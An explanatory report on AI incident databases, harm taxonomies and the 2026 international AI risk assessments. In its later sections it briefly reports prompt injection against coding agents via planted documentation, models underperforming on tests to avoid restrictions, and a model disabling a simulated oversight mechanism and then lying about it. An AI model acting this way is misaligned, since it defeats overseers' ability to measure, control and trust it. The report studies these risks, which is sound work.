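Mylius separated the calls because commentary in the articles was contributing to wrong ratings. If a columnist wrote that the welfare system had destroyed a family, for example, the second call would receive only the facts, which might be a month without benefit and the start of eviction proceedings. This reduces the influence of dramatic writing, but it also makes the second call depend entirely on the first, so if the first misses the eviction, the second can rate only the lost money.

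Early spot-checks suggested that roughly 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more careful check. Two expert reviewers separately classified ten incidents, then discussed their differences and agreed on a final answer for each. The team compared eight language models' classifications with those answers. For severity, it used a score where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, and where large disagreements lower the score more than small ones.

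Before their discussion, the two experts' agreement on severity was only 0.31, which is "fair" on the usual scale. Several models matched the answers the experts later agreed on at least as closely. On the AI Act's risk levels, four of the eight models did worse than chance. After the team clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' level of agreement on all five classifications.

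The team tested the instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to refine them, so the final result probably makes the model look somewhat better than it is. How well the experts agreed with each other matters more for anyone using the tracker. Two people with backgrounds in AI research read the same reports under the same instructions and often disagreed about how severe the harm was, so a model can match their level of agreement and still be unreliable. The tracker's severity charts are therefore better for finding serious incidents to read about than for showing that harm got slightly worse from one year to the next.

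### What 499 generative AI incidents involved

Li and colleagues classified 499 incidents by hand. They took these from the AIID and AIAAIC, keeping only cases in which generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video) was at fault. They left out the OECD's monitor because it selects entries automatically and defines incidents more broadly.

Two researchers practised on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately and discussed every disagreement until they agreed. For each incident they recorded up to two harms, up to two groups of people affected, and every failure that contributed. If a report did not make clear whether anyone had suffered harm, they assumed that someone had. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have their dog put down, they coded the incident as if the decision had been wrong. This approach keeps uncertain cases in the data, but it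 means some of the 499 harms may never have happened.

Harm to autonomy was the most common category, with 178 occurrences, almost all of them impersonation or identity theft (108) or the loss of copyright or rights over one's likeness (69). Political manipulation or interference came up 95 times. Physical harm came up only nine times, including five cases of loss of life.

The researchers also found a harm missing from the earlier literature they reviewed. Several magazines received so many poor AI-generated submissions that they closed their online submission portals. Li and colleagues call this "overburdening ecosystems" and recorded 26 examples. A company could easily miss this kind of harm before release, because the text generator does what its user asked and the person harmed is an editor who has never used it.

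Most of the incidents harmed people or organisations that were not using the AI system. In 301 of the 499, the failure lay in how somebody used the system, and 198 involved malicious use, often of deepfakes. The failure that most often harmed users was hallucination, in which a system presents false information as fact. Some harms required two failures, as when a model invented legal cases and they reached a court because a lawyer had not checked them.

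These results suggest that testing a model's accuracy mainly protects its users, while most of the harm in these reports fell on others. By contrast, an earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found that most harmed the person using the system and were not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI. That is plausible, since deepfakes normally harm someone other than the user, but the earlier study used language models to classify its incidents, so some of the difference may come from the method. Journalists are also drawn to deepfakes, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that reports probably overrepresent them and underrepresent things people conceal, such as unauthorised use of AI at work.

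### How the harm came about

Knowing who suffered doesn't tell a regulator what to change. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces the chain of events between the use of an AI system and the harm. From more than 200 AIID incidents that CSET had already studied in depth, Hoffmann derived six mechanisms:

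- **Harm by design:** the developer builds a system to do harm, such as an app that makes fake nude images of real people.
- **Misuse:** a user turns a system to harm against the developer's intentions, as when members of the forum 4chan made a voice generator produce hateful speech in celebrities' voices.
- **Attacks on AI systems:** somebody makes a system misbehave, often with prompts that get round its safeguards.
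- **AI failure:** the system makes errors, breaks down or produces biased results, such as a false face match that leads to a wrongful arrest.
- **Failure of human oversight:** the people who are supposed to catch the system's mistakes don't.
- **Integration harm:** the system works as intended, but using it in that setting does damage.

In one failure of oversight, a testing company used voice recognition to find people who had sat English tests for others. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious, a rate that should have raised doubts about the software. Two members of staff had to agree before a flagged result became invalid, but staff still invalidated more than half of the flagged results. The British government cancelled visas because of the results and began deportations.

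Chicago's gunfire detectors are an example of integration harm. The police department introduced a system that listens for shots, and over the next six years it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice the previous number. Officers then took longer to reach people who had called the emergency number, and were less likely to make an arrest when they arrived. A test of how well the microphones recognise gunfire would not have revealed the harm, because it came from a shortage of police officers.

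The original incidents were not a random sample, so Hoffmann checked the categories against 200 incidents drawn at random from the AIID. AI failure contributed to 89 of them, more than any other mechanism. In 48, too little was known about the AI system to tell misuse from harm by design. The distinction matters because misuse calls for action against the user and harm by design calls for action against the developer.

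Hoffmann concludes that most incidents involve unintentional harm. This depends partly on Hoffmann's rule of coding harm as unintentional unless there was evidence of intent. The conclusion seems to conflict with the many malicious cases in the generative AI study, but the CSET sample includes older and narrower systems, such as driver assistance and face recognition.

Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities, but this conclusion needs more caution. The incidents show that simple, single-purpose systems can do serious damage. They don't establish how risk correlates with capability, because that would require knowing how widely people use weak and strong systems, and they provide little evidence about abilities that no earlier system had.

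### What a count leaves out

All these studies start from publicly reported events, and some events are much more likely to be reported than others. Atherton and McGregor expect the AI Incident Database (AIID) to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. Its early entries came largely from Google searches, in which a research assistant opened promising links from the first three pages of results, according to the AIID. Harms to marginalised groups, inside private organisations or in routine administration are more likely to be missing. A country with few journalists and closed court records could have many AI harms but hardly any entries in the database.

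Sometimes even the organisation using a system doesn't know that the system is harming people. Hoffmann describes an algorithm that allocated hours of home care to disabled people in Arkansas. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and calculated the wrong hours for more than 19% of the people in the program. People complained repeatedly, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. Without the lawsuit, the public record might have shown that some patients were unhappy, but not that an AI incident had occurred.

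Slow harms are missing for a different reason, which is that they build up gradually instead of occurring as single events. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* page reports that only one incident has a score above negligible for direct environmental damage. That count is weak evidence of AI's effect on the environment, because a data centre's electricity use is continuous and does not register as an incident. The same is true of pupils who gradually stop learning to write because a chatbot does it for them.

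Even a complete list of incidents would not show how dangerous a system is without a measure of how much people use it. The number of recorded incidents is roughly the number of uses, multiplied by the harms per use, multiplied by the share of harms that anyone records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that employers in two countries use the same kind of program to sort job applications:

| Invented example | Country A | Country B |
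|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 30 | 6 |
| Applications sorted | 60 million | 2 million |
| Recorded incidents per million applications | 0.5 | 3 |
| Share of harms recorded | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| Actual harms | 300 | 600 |
| Actual harms per million applications | 5 | 300 |

Country A looks five times worse than country B by raw count. After dividing by use, country B looks six times worse, and after also allowing for unreported harms, it looks 60 times worse. A minister in country B who saw only the raw count might wrongly conclude that her country was doing better.

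Mengesha and colleagues tried to make this correction with real data for chatbots and self-harm. They asked how many conversations in the United States involved users seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. No source gives either number, so they started from an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and scaled it to the estimated number of Americans using any chatbot. They then used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often the chatbots responded badly.

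They estimated that there were about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024, 2.4 million of them with a bad response, and 12 million in 2025, 4 million of them with a bad response. The number of bad responses rose by about two-thirds, while their share fell from 60% to about 33%. Matching entries in the AIID rose from two to 12 over the same period. The estimates suggest that the average conversation became safer while the number of conversations tripled, but somebody who looked only at the database might conclude that chatbots had become six times more dangerous.

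The estimates are rough. OpenAI's tests used especially challenging conversations, so they probably exaggerate how often chatbots respond badly in ordinary ones. The calculation also assumes that ChatGPT is typical of other chatbots, including the companion apps popular with teenagers. When the researchers ran a simulation that allowed for errors, 59% of the results showed use rising while harm per conversation fell, 10% showed both rising, and 32% were too unclear to classify.

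Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't announce their attempts and failed attacks go unreported. For harms that are very common or very private, they recommend using surveys and data from the companies that run the systems instead of incident reports. Legal duties to report, which a later section covers, will not soon provide the missing data, since neither the EU's rules nor California's require the authorities to publish the reports they receive. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) proposes keeping a database of AI systems before anything goes wrong. This would show where the systems are, but someone would still have to count how often people use them.

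## How catalogues of harms and risks are built

An editor who tags an incident, or a company that lists what could go wrong with its product, needs a set of categories. A team led from MIT has found 74 documents that each propose a general classification of AI risks, even though its search excluded lists for a single industry and anything not in English.

Lists of AI harms and risks often use the same word for different problems. One list may use "privacy" to cover chatbots repeating personal details from their training data, while another may use it to mean freedom from government surveillance. A team at MIT tried to fix this by combining existing catalogues into one. Other groups started from incidents and arrived at rather different categories.

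### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database that its makers offer as a common reference for researchers, companies, auditors and regulators (MIT AI Risk Repository, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*). In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe how they built it.

In April 2024 the team searched a database of academic papers and seven preprint servers for documents that combined a term for AI with one for risk and one for a framework or review. Including references they followed up and suggestions from experts, they had 17,288 documents, which was too many to read. Two researchers therefore used software that learns from each decision to accept or reject a document and shows the most promising ones next. They planned to stop once several conditions held, one of which was that the last 50 documents had all been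 irrelevant. This plan nearly led them to stop too early, because the software had ranked one of four papers that the team already knew to be important several thousand places further down. A different model brought up that paper almost at once. The team eventually kept 43 documents.

The database search supplied only 21 of those. People have since recommended another 122 documents, and the team accepted 31 of them. In total, 40 of the 74 frameworks are in the repository because somebody suggested them. Recommendations are a sensible way to find obscure reports, but they probably favour frameworks by people who already know the repository.

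Five researchers then copied every category and subcategory of risk into a spreadsheet, keeping the original wording and the page number. Each entry records one risk as one document describes it, so if ten frameworks warn about biased hiring software, the database has ten entries for it. The team used "risk" more loosely than product safety engineers do, to mean the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence connected with developing or deploying AI. An entry can be a hazard (software that fails in unfamiliar conditions), a harm (damage to the environment) or a circumstance that makes hazards more likely (companies racing each other to release products).

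Sorting the entries was harder because some frameworks classify risks by how they arise and others by what they do to people. The team couldn't merge the two kinds, so they built two classifications. For each, they took an existing scheme, tried to fit the entries into it, changed it where entries didn't fit, and tried again.

The Causal Taxonomy grew out of a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It asks three questions about each risk:

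- Does it come from a decision or action by a human, by an AI system, or by something else, such as the interaction between them?
- Is it an expected result of pursuing some goal, or an unexpected one?
- Does it occur before or after deployment?

Each question also has an "other" answer for unclear cases. If someone uses a language model to write fake news for political gain, the answers are "human", "intentional" and "after deployment".

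The Domain Taxonomy began as a 2022 list that sorted risks from language models into six areas. Many entries about unsafe or malfunctioning systems did not fit any of these, so the team added a seventh. The seven domains, each divided into subdomains, are discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations.

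Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) reported the results for the first version in *The AI Risk Repository*. The fourth version came out in December 2025 and added nine frameworks, including one from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a British government paper, and the study of 499 generative AI incidents described above (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025).

| | First version (August 2024) | Fourth version (December 2025) |
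|---|---|---|
| Frameworks | 43 | 74 |
| Risks | 777 | 1,725 |
| Subdomains | 23 | 24 |
| Caused by AI / by humans | 51% / 34% | 42% / 38% |
| Intentional / unintentional | 35% / 37% | 35% / 35% |
| Before / after deployment | 10% / 65% | 13% / 62% |
| Subdomains in an average framework | 7 | 8 |

The percentages describe what the frameworks discuss, so the change in the fourth row between 2024 and 2025 doesn't show that AI systems became less to blame. The team added 31 frameworks and widened the "other" answer to include risks that arise from interaction between people and AI. That answer's share rose from 15% to 21%. A later section explains why nobody can measure risk by adding up such entries.

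### Two catalogues that start from incidents

CSET, the Georgetown research centre behind the six mechanisms of harm in the previous section, made its AI Harm Framework for researchers and organisations that track harm. According to *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), CSET based the framework on a year of annotating about 100 incidents from the AIID.

An AI harm in this framework has four elements: an entity (a person, place or thing), a harm it experienced or could have experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The AI needn't be the only cause, but the harm must depend on what it did, as in the AIID's test. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had failed to apply its brakes after a maintenance check. The train used AI, but Hoffmann and Frase do not count the crash as an AI harm.

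The coder then classifies the harm as tangible or intangible. Tangible harm is material, so an outsider can observe and verify it, as with an injury, a financial loss or a damaged car. Intangible harm, such as distress or a violation of privacy, usually can't be observed directly. The coder also distinguishes a "harm event", in which harm definitely occurred, from a "harm issue", in which it reasonably could have. Users decide almost everything else. For example, a vehicle repair depot could add lost time as a tangible harm. Users can even choose a definition of AI, but they have to write it down.

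The third catalogue comes from AIAAIC, which runs one of the incident databases described earlier. More than 25 volunteers answered an open call in 2023 and met at least every two weeks to work on it. In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) argue that existing lists mostly serve practitioners and governments. They drew on more than 1,500 documented incidents and issues to write one that campaigners, journalists, teachers and ordinary citizens could use too.

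The catalogue divides nine types of harm, such as physical, psychological, and financial and business harm, into 69 specific harms with short definitions. Each entry records one specific harm in one incident, marked "actual" if the sources state that it happened and "potential" if they suggest that it reasonably could. Annotators can record any number of harms for an incident. The group left out causes so that the categories would work for any technology.

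The two catalogues also differ in scope. For decades, American doctors used a formula for kidney function that included a multiplier for race and underestimated the risk to African-American patients. When CSET adapted its framework for the AIID, it defined AI in a way that excludes such formulas, so the framework does not count this as an AI harm. The volunteers' taxonomy also covers algorithms and automation, so it would include this harm.

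### One phone call under three schemes

Suppose a scammer uses software to clone a man's voice from a holiday video. He calls the man's 78-year-old grandmother, pretends to be her grandson, and says he has caused a car accident and needs €9,000 for a lawyer. She sends the money. When she learns the truth, she is ashamed and stops answering the phone.

Under MIT's Causal Taxonomy, the case is human-caused, intentional and post-deployment. Its domain is malicious actors and misuse, and its subdomain is fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, whose definition mentions impersonating a trusted person for money. These labels don't record whether she lost anything, or how much, because the classification scheme was built for things that might happen.

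A coder using CSET's framework would identify the pensioner as the entity and record a harm event, with her financial loss as a tangible harm. The harm is linked to AI if she would not have believed an ordinary impersonator, which is likely but hard to prove. Her shame is an intangible harm, which the general framework can include, but the version CSET made for the AIID has no category for psychological harm. If her bank had blocked the transfer, the coder would record the call as a harm issue instead.

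The call produces several entries under the volunteers' taxonomy. The grandson suffers a loss of autonomy through impersonation or identity theft, though he may never have heard of the call. The pensioner suffers a financial loss and arguably manipulation, which the taxonomy treats as psychological harm. If a newspaper reports the payment but only hints at her distress, the financial loss counts as actual and the anxiety as potential.

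None of these classifications is wrong, but they don't translate into one another, as two similar cases show.

| Event | MIT subdomain | CSET framework | Volunteers' taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cloned voice tricks the pensioner out of €9,000 | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Tangible: financial loss | Impersonation; financial loss; manipulation |
| A faulty banking assistant sends her €9,000 to the wrong account | Lack of capability or robustness | Tangible: financial loss | Financial loss |
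| A man makes a fake sexual image of a colleague | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Intangible: psychological and reputational harm | Harassment; objectification |

The CSET framework groups the fraud with the banking error because the consequence is the same, while MIT's domains group it with the fake image because in both cases somebody used AI to exploit or humiliate another person. This is slightly odd, because the domains are supposed to classify risks by their effects, and "malicious actors and misuse" is a category of cause. A country that reported its AI harms under MIT's domains could not say how many people had lost money, and a country that recorded only financial losses could not say how many of the losses resulted from crime.

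### Would two people choose the same category?

A shared list helps only if people in different offices use it in the same way, and there is little evidence that they do. In the MIT project, one person sorted each entry and discussed it with the team where necessary. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether outsiders can use the taxonomies reliably. They did measure agreement for earlier steps; in a trial of the screening, for example, two researchers made the same decision on 21 of 23 documents. But deciding whether a paper is relevant is easier than deciding what kind of risk it describes.

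Hoffmann and Frase found that annotators agreed most consistently about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harms, though they gave no figures. In one incident, an automatic camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, while others might say the fans or the referee suffered emotional harm. Partly for this reason, CSET keeps tangible harm separate, so that organisations can at least pool the data they are likely to agree on.

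Abercrombie and colleagues went further and built a tool that calculates Krippendorff's alpha, a score that equals 1 when annotators agree perfectly. Over nine rounds, the volunteers made more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents and rewrote definitions that caused disagreement. Abercrombie and colleagues do not report the scores. Even a high score would have been hard to interpret, because the annotators had written the definitions themselves and nobody outside the group had tried using them.

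The only published figure for agreement on MIT's domains comes from *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025). It used GPT-4o to sort the repository's entries into the seven domains, and the results matched the human classifications 83% of the time. Many of the mismatches concerned the boundary between cause and consequence. For example, one entry describes the risk from an ideal system used for a purpose its creators did not intend. The MIT team had filed it under AI system safety, while GPT-4o put it under malicious actors, and either seems reasonable. The test covered only the seven domains, and agreement on the 24 subdomains would probably be lower.

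### What developers write down

Coverage is also uneven. The average framework in the repository covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the most complete one covers 20. Only 7% of the frameworks mention risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3% mention the welfare of AI systems. A risk that few frameworks mention might be neglected or simply unimportant, so it helps to compare the lists with other evidence.

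Rao and colleagues built a catalogue of risks from model cards, the documents in which developers describe an AI model's uses and limits. In July 2024 they collected 461,181 cards from Hugging Face, a website where people share models. Only 64,116 cards (14%) had a section related to risk, and about 85% of those sections contained no real information, mostly because developers had left the template unchanged. After removing copies, they had 2,672 cards with distinct risk sections. They used GPT-4o to extract the risks, checked the results by hand and identified 2,863 distinct risks.

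Some of these entries are precise, such as poor performance on texts longer than 128 tokens (word fragments). Others, such as "makes mistakes", could describe any model. One risk listed for a video generator is that it "outputs realistic faces", which is true whether a film studio or a fraudster is using it. Rao and colleagues reasonably argue that an entry should at least describe the situation in which harm might occur.

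They then compared the developers' risks with an earlier version of the MIT repository and with 869 incidents from the AIID. The developers wrote mostly about discrimination and toxicity (44% of mentions) and about system safety and failures (37%). Those domains account for 27% and 24% of the incidents, so the developers were worrying about real problems. The gaps are in the other domains:

| Domain | Developers' model cards | Researchers' frameworks | Recorded incidents |
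|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15% of the incidents. But a developer of voice-cloning software who consulted other developers' model cards might find plenty about accents that such software handles badly and little about scammers using it to defraud pensioners.

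Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers overlook malicious use, but the evidence is much better for developers. People sorted the researchers' risks, while GPT-4o sorted the incidents. In the 83% test, GPT-4o put 32 entries under malicious use that people had put elsewhere, about 3% of the 967 entries the study counted in the repository. The difference in method could therefore explain a good part of the five-point gap between researchers and incidents, but it can't explain the gap between developers (4%) and incidents (22%).

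The developers' percentages include copied text. If a thousand people adapt a popular model and keep its warning about bias, the warning counts a thousand times. The incidents, as the previous section showed, underrepresent slow harms, so researchers may be right to write more about inequality than journalists do.

### Why the lists keep multiplying

An obvious complaint about this work is that each attempt to organise the field adds another list to it. The MIT team produced two new taxonomies while trying to unify the existing ones, and the model-card study produced a new catalogue. IAPP's *Naming the unseen*, an article from a professional body for privacy specialists, notes that the abundance of frameworks can leave professionals more confused than confident. In the paper presenting their own list, Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that a UN advisory body has called a comprehensive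 list of AI risks for all time a "fool's errand".

The lists overlap more than this suggests. Abercrombie and colleagues compared their nine types of harm with eight other taxonomies, including those of the OECD, CSET and Microsoft. Seven of the eight cover psychological harm, seven cover political and economic harm, and six cover physical harm. But only three cover environmental harm, and only three cover autonomy, the category in which the volunteers put impersonation. Lists that share a heading such as "psychological harm" may also define it differently.

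The usual reply is that different users need different categories. The police need to know that the call to the pensioner was a crime and which software the caller used. A consumer agency wants to know how much money people are losing to criminals or faulty products. The software's developer wants to know what the product allowed the caller to do. One set of categories would serve at least two of them badly. Some disagreements are also about principle, so tidying the categories won't resolve them. The volunteers' taxonomy counts underpaid labour in AI development as a harm, and MIT's includes the welfare of AI systems. Abercrombie and colleagues call taxonomies "political projects", and whoever chooses the categories influences what regulators later see in their statistics.

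This reply justifies having several sets of categories, but not recording only the category. If a database keeps the facts of the call (who made it, with what software, whose voice he used, what the pensioner lost), anyone can reclassify it later for another purpose. The label "financial loss" alone doesn't show that there was a fraud. The AI Incident Database (AIID) keeps the original reports and lets outside groups classify the incidents in their own ways. Its *List of taxonomies* includes CSET's, MIT's and one for technical failures, and each contributing group is responsible for its own. MIT and CSET have since together mapped more than 1,000 laws and other governance documents to several taxonomies, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026).

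Reclassifying an incident still depends on what somebody wrote down at the time. A local reporter would probably mention the €9,000 and the grandson's voice but might not know which program the caller used.

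## How broad assessments of AI risk are made

In 2026, two expert groups published reports that assess AI risks broadly enough to help a government set priorities. The International AI Safety Report came out in February, and a preliminary report from the UN's scientific panel on AI followed in July. Both groups mainly reviewed existing research and judged what it supported, so their conclusions depend heavily on who the reviewers were and which research they considered.

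### The International AI Safety Report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition of a series that governments commissioned at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project and has final responsibility for the text. The writing team of over 30 members had full discretion over the content, but the report makes no policy recommendations.

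The team sent early drafts to specialists in each subject. It then sent a combined draft to nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior scientists, and reviewers from civil society and industry. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. They could comment but had no veto. These companies know things about their models that outsiders don't, which makes their comments valuable but also means the writers can't always check what they say. The published list of 29 nominating countries includes China but not the United States, where developers produced almost two-thirds of the notable AI models of 2024.

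The report covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, and only "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what such systems can do. It would not cover a program that only scores welfare claims. The 2025 edition also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition omits these subjects, partly to complement the UN's work, so their absence doesn't mean the problems have become smaller.

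The writers used evidence published before December 2025. For some risks, such as fraud using AI-generated media, they had many real cases to study. For risks that depend on future AI abilities, they relied on laboratory studies, modelling exercises and theoretical arguments. Each section on a risk lists the main gaps in the evidence.

Where experts disagree, Bengio and colleagues describe the opposing views and try to explain the difference. One example is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Some experts consider human extinction a plausible outcome. Others think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave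 and where people will use them. They explain the disagreement well but don't report how many experts hold each view, which a minister would probably want to know.

### The UN Panel's preliminary report

The UN General Assembly limited its Panel to analysing existing research. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must continue to disclose them. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to the United Nations.

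The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met in March and had three months to write its report. It met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Members promised not to take instructions from any government, and the UN University staff who helped with drafting answered to the Panel on matters of substance. The Panel describes no outside review of the draft, but plans wider consultation for later publications. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

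The haste led to some errors. According to the executive summary, automated chemistry laboratories have sped up materials discovery more than tenfold, but in the body of the report the tenfold figure refers to the amount of data they process. A laboratory can process ten times as much data without finding ten times as many useful materials. Errors like this don't undermine the main findings, but anyone quoting the summary should check the body first.

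The Panel's report has a much wider scope than the Safety Report, covering health, education, farming, the economy, security, the environment, human rights, culture and child safety. However, the Panel's mandate excludes military uses, so its assessment of AI's overall risk does not cover autonomous weapons, or the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies in the military domain.

The report records "a broad consensus", and no member is expected to endorse every point. The Panel sets out competing estimates on some subjects, especially the economy, but it doesn't identify the points on which its members differed. A government can fairly cite the report as what 40 scientists broadly accept, but not as proof that all 40 accept any particular sentence.

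The two reports are also less independent than they look. Bengio co-chairs the Panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, and two other members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the Safety Report. The Panel cites the Safety Report for several of its main claims. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between separate groups would be.

### What they conclude

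Neither group gives the overall risk a number or a grade. Bengio and colleagues conclude that some risks are already causing documented harm, while others are uncertain but could be severe. They say safeguards are improving, but no combination of them is fully reliable. The Panel warns that the gap between fast-improving AI abilities and slower risk management may lead to catastrophic outcomes. It also finds no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which plan and act towards goals using software tools, will follow their instructions. The Panel doesn't estimate how likely either problem is.

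According to both reports, AI is improving faster than people's ability to measure it. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95% in 2026, according to the Panel. When several models get nearly everything right, a test can no longer show which is the most capable. Models can also distort the results. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on ability tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. In another experiment, a model told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what it had done.

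Such experiments show what models can do under particular instructions, but not how often they do it in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence up to the end of 2025, that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for loss of control, mainly because they could not carry out long plans reliably. In July, the Panel found that current oversight could not adequately manage the risk. The two findings are compatible, since the first is about abilities and the second about safeguards, but someone who read only one of them would get a different impression of the risk.

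The evidence on cybersecurity is more concrete. The Panel cites CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent has to reproduce known software vulnerabilities. The best systems succeeded in 22.6% of the tasks in 2025 and 83.1% a year later. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and, with the help of advanced models, 423 in April 2026.

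The Firefox figure is only partly evidence of danger, because attackers can no longer use a bug that Mozilla has fixed. Skill at finding bugs helps both attackers and defenders, and Bengio and colleagues leave open which will benefit more. There is therefore strong evidence that AI has become very good at finding vulnerabilities, but much weaker evidence that it has made computers less secure overall.

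The Panel contrasts a fall of roughly 15% in the employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, relative to other workers, with Danish data that show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. It takes this as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. Institutions may explain the contrast, but it could also arise because the American result covers only young workers. Bengio and colleagues report that research in both the United States and Denmark found no link between AI and overall employment, and that several other studies found declines among people early in their careers. Comparing young Americans with young Danes would give better evidence about the effect of institutions.

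### Testing the system that people use

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI argues that evaluators must test the whole deployed system, including the model's tools, environment and users, and not just the model. In the earlier welfare example, the model's score of 93 caused no harm until the city connected the scores to its payment system.

Several results in the two reports support this view. Attackers hid malicious instructions in documentation and code that AI coding agents were likely to read, and the agents ran the harmful commands in up to 84% of attempts. This failure can't occur when evaluators test a model without outside files. In another case, machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A medical assistant could pass every test in English and still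 be dangerous in a clinic that relies on such a translation.

Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed.

Bengio and colleagues write that the risk of loss of control depends partly on the AI's setting: how critical the connected systems are, what resources the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. An agent that can rent cloud servers has opportunities to copy itself that the same model lacks when it answers questions for a furniture shop.

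The amount of work makes assessment difficult. One model can be part of thousands of products, and its developer, the companies that build on it and their customers each control a different part of the final system. Testing the model is still worthwhile, because a dangerous ability found in it may affect every product that uses it. But somebody also has to test the products, and the Panel acknowledges that methods for evaluating agents are underdeveloped. The Panel's principle seems right, but nobody has a standard way of applying it yet.

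### What the Panel could not conclude

The Panel gives examples of subjects on which it can't yet draw confident scientific conclusions:

- whether productivity gains on individual tasks will add up to gains for whole economies;
- how AI will affect the labour market, including the quality of new jobs;
- how much AI increases the risk that non-state groups will misuse biology or chemistry, for example to start a pandemic;
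- how large the environmental effects are over the whole life of AI systems;
- what the global supply chain does to people and places, from mining to the disposal of old hardware;
- whether the tools of AI governance work in practice;
- how effects on individuals add up to changes in culture, civic life and people's shared understanding of the truth.

The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, such as laws, codes of ethics and technical standards, and found that they rarely come with any measure of real-world effect. A government could therefore adopt many of them without knowing whether they had made anyone safer.

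The Panel reports that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological agents, but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. This was a sensible precaution, but the tests did not show that the models would provide such help.

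### Scenarios and expert forecasts

Research on existing systems can't settle what AI will be able to do in a few years. Assessors therefore also use scenarios and structured surveys, in which experts put numbers on their expectations. The OECD worked with Bengio and colleagues to include four scenarios for 2030 in the Safety Report:

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | How it could come about |
|---|---|---|
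| Progress stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | Larger training runs stop paying off, or investment collapses |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant for work on a computer, but poor at learning new skills | Methods still improve, but investors see lower returns |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can do many month-long professional tasks | Computing power and data keep growing, and new methods overcome current weaknesses |
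| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive work | Major breakthroughs, with AI doing more of the work of developing AI |

The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible and gives no probabilities, so they can help test whether a policy would work in different futures but not show which future to expect. By July 2026 the Panel found that progress had not slowed and might be accelerating. An index that combines about 40 benchmarks had risen by 15.3 points a year since April 2024, compared with 8.1 points a year before that. The first two scenarios therefore look a little less likely than when the OECD drew them up.

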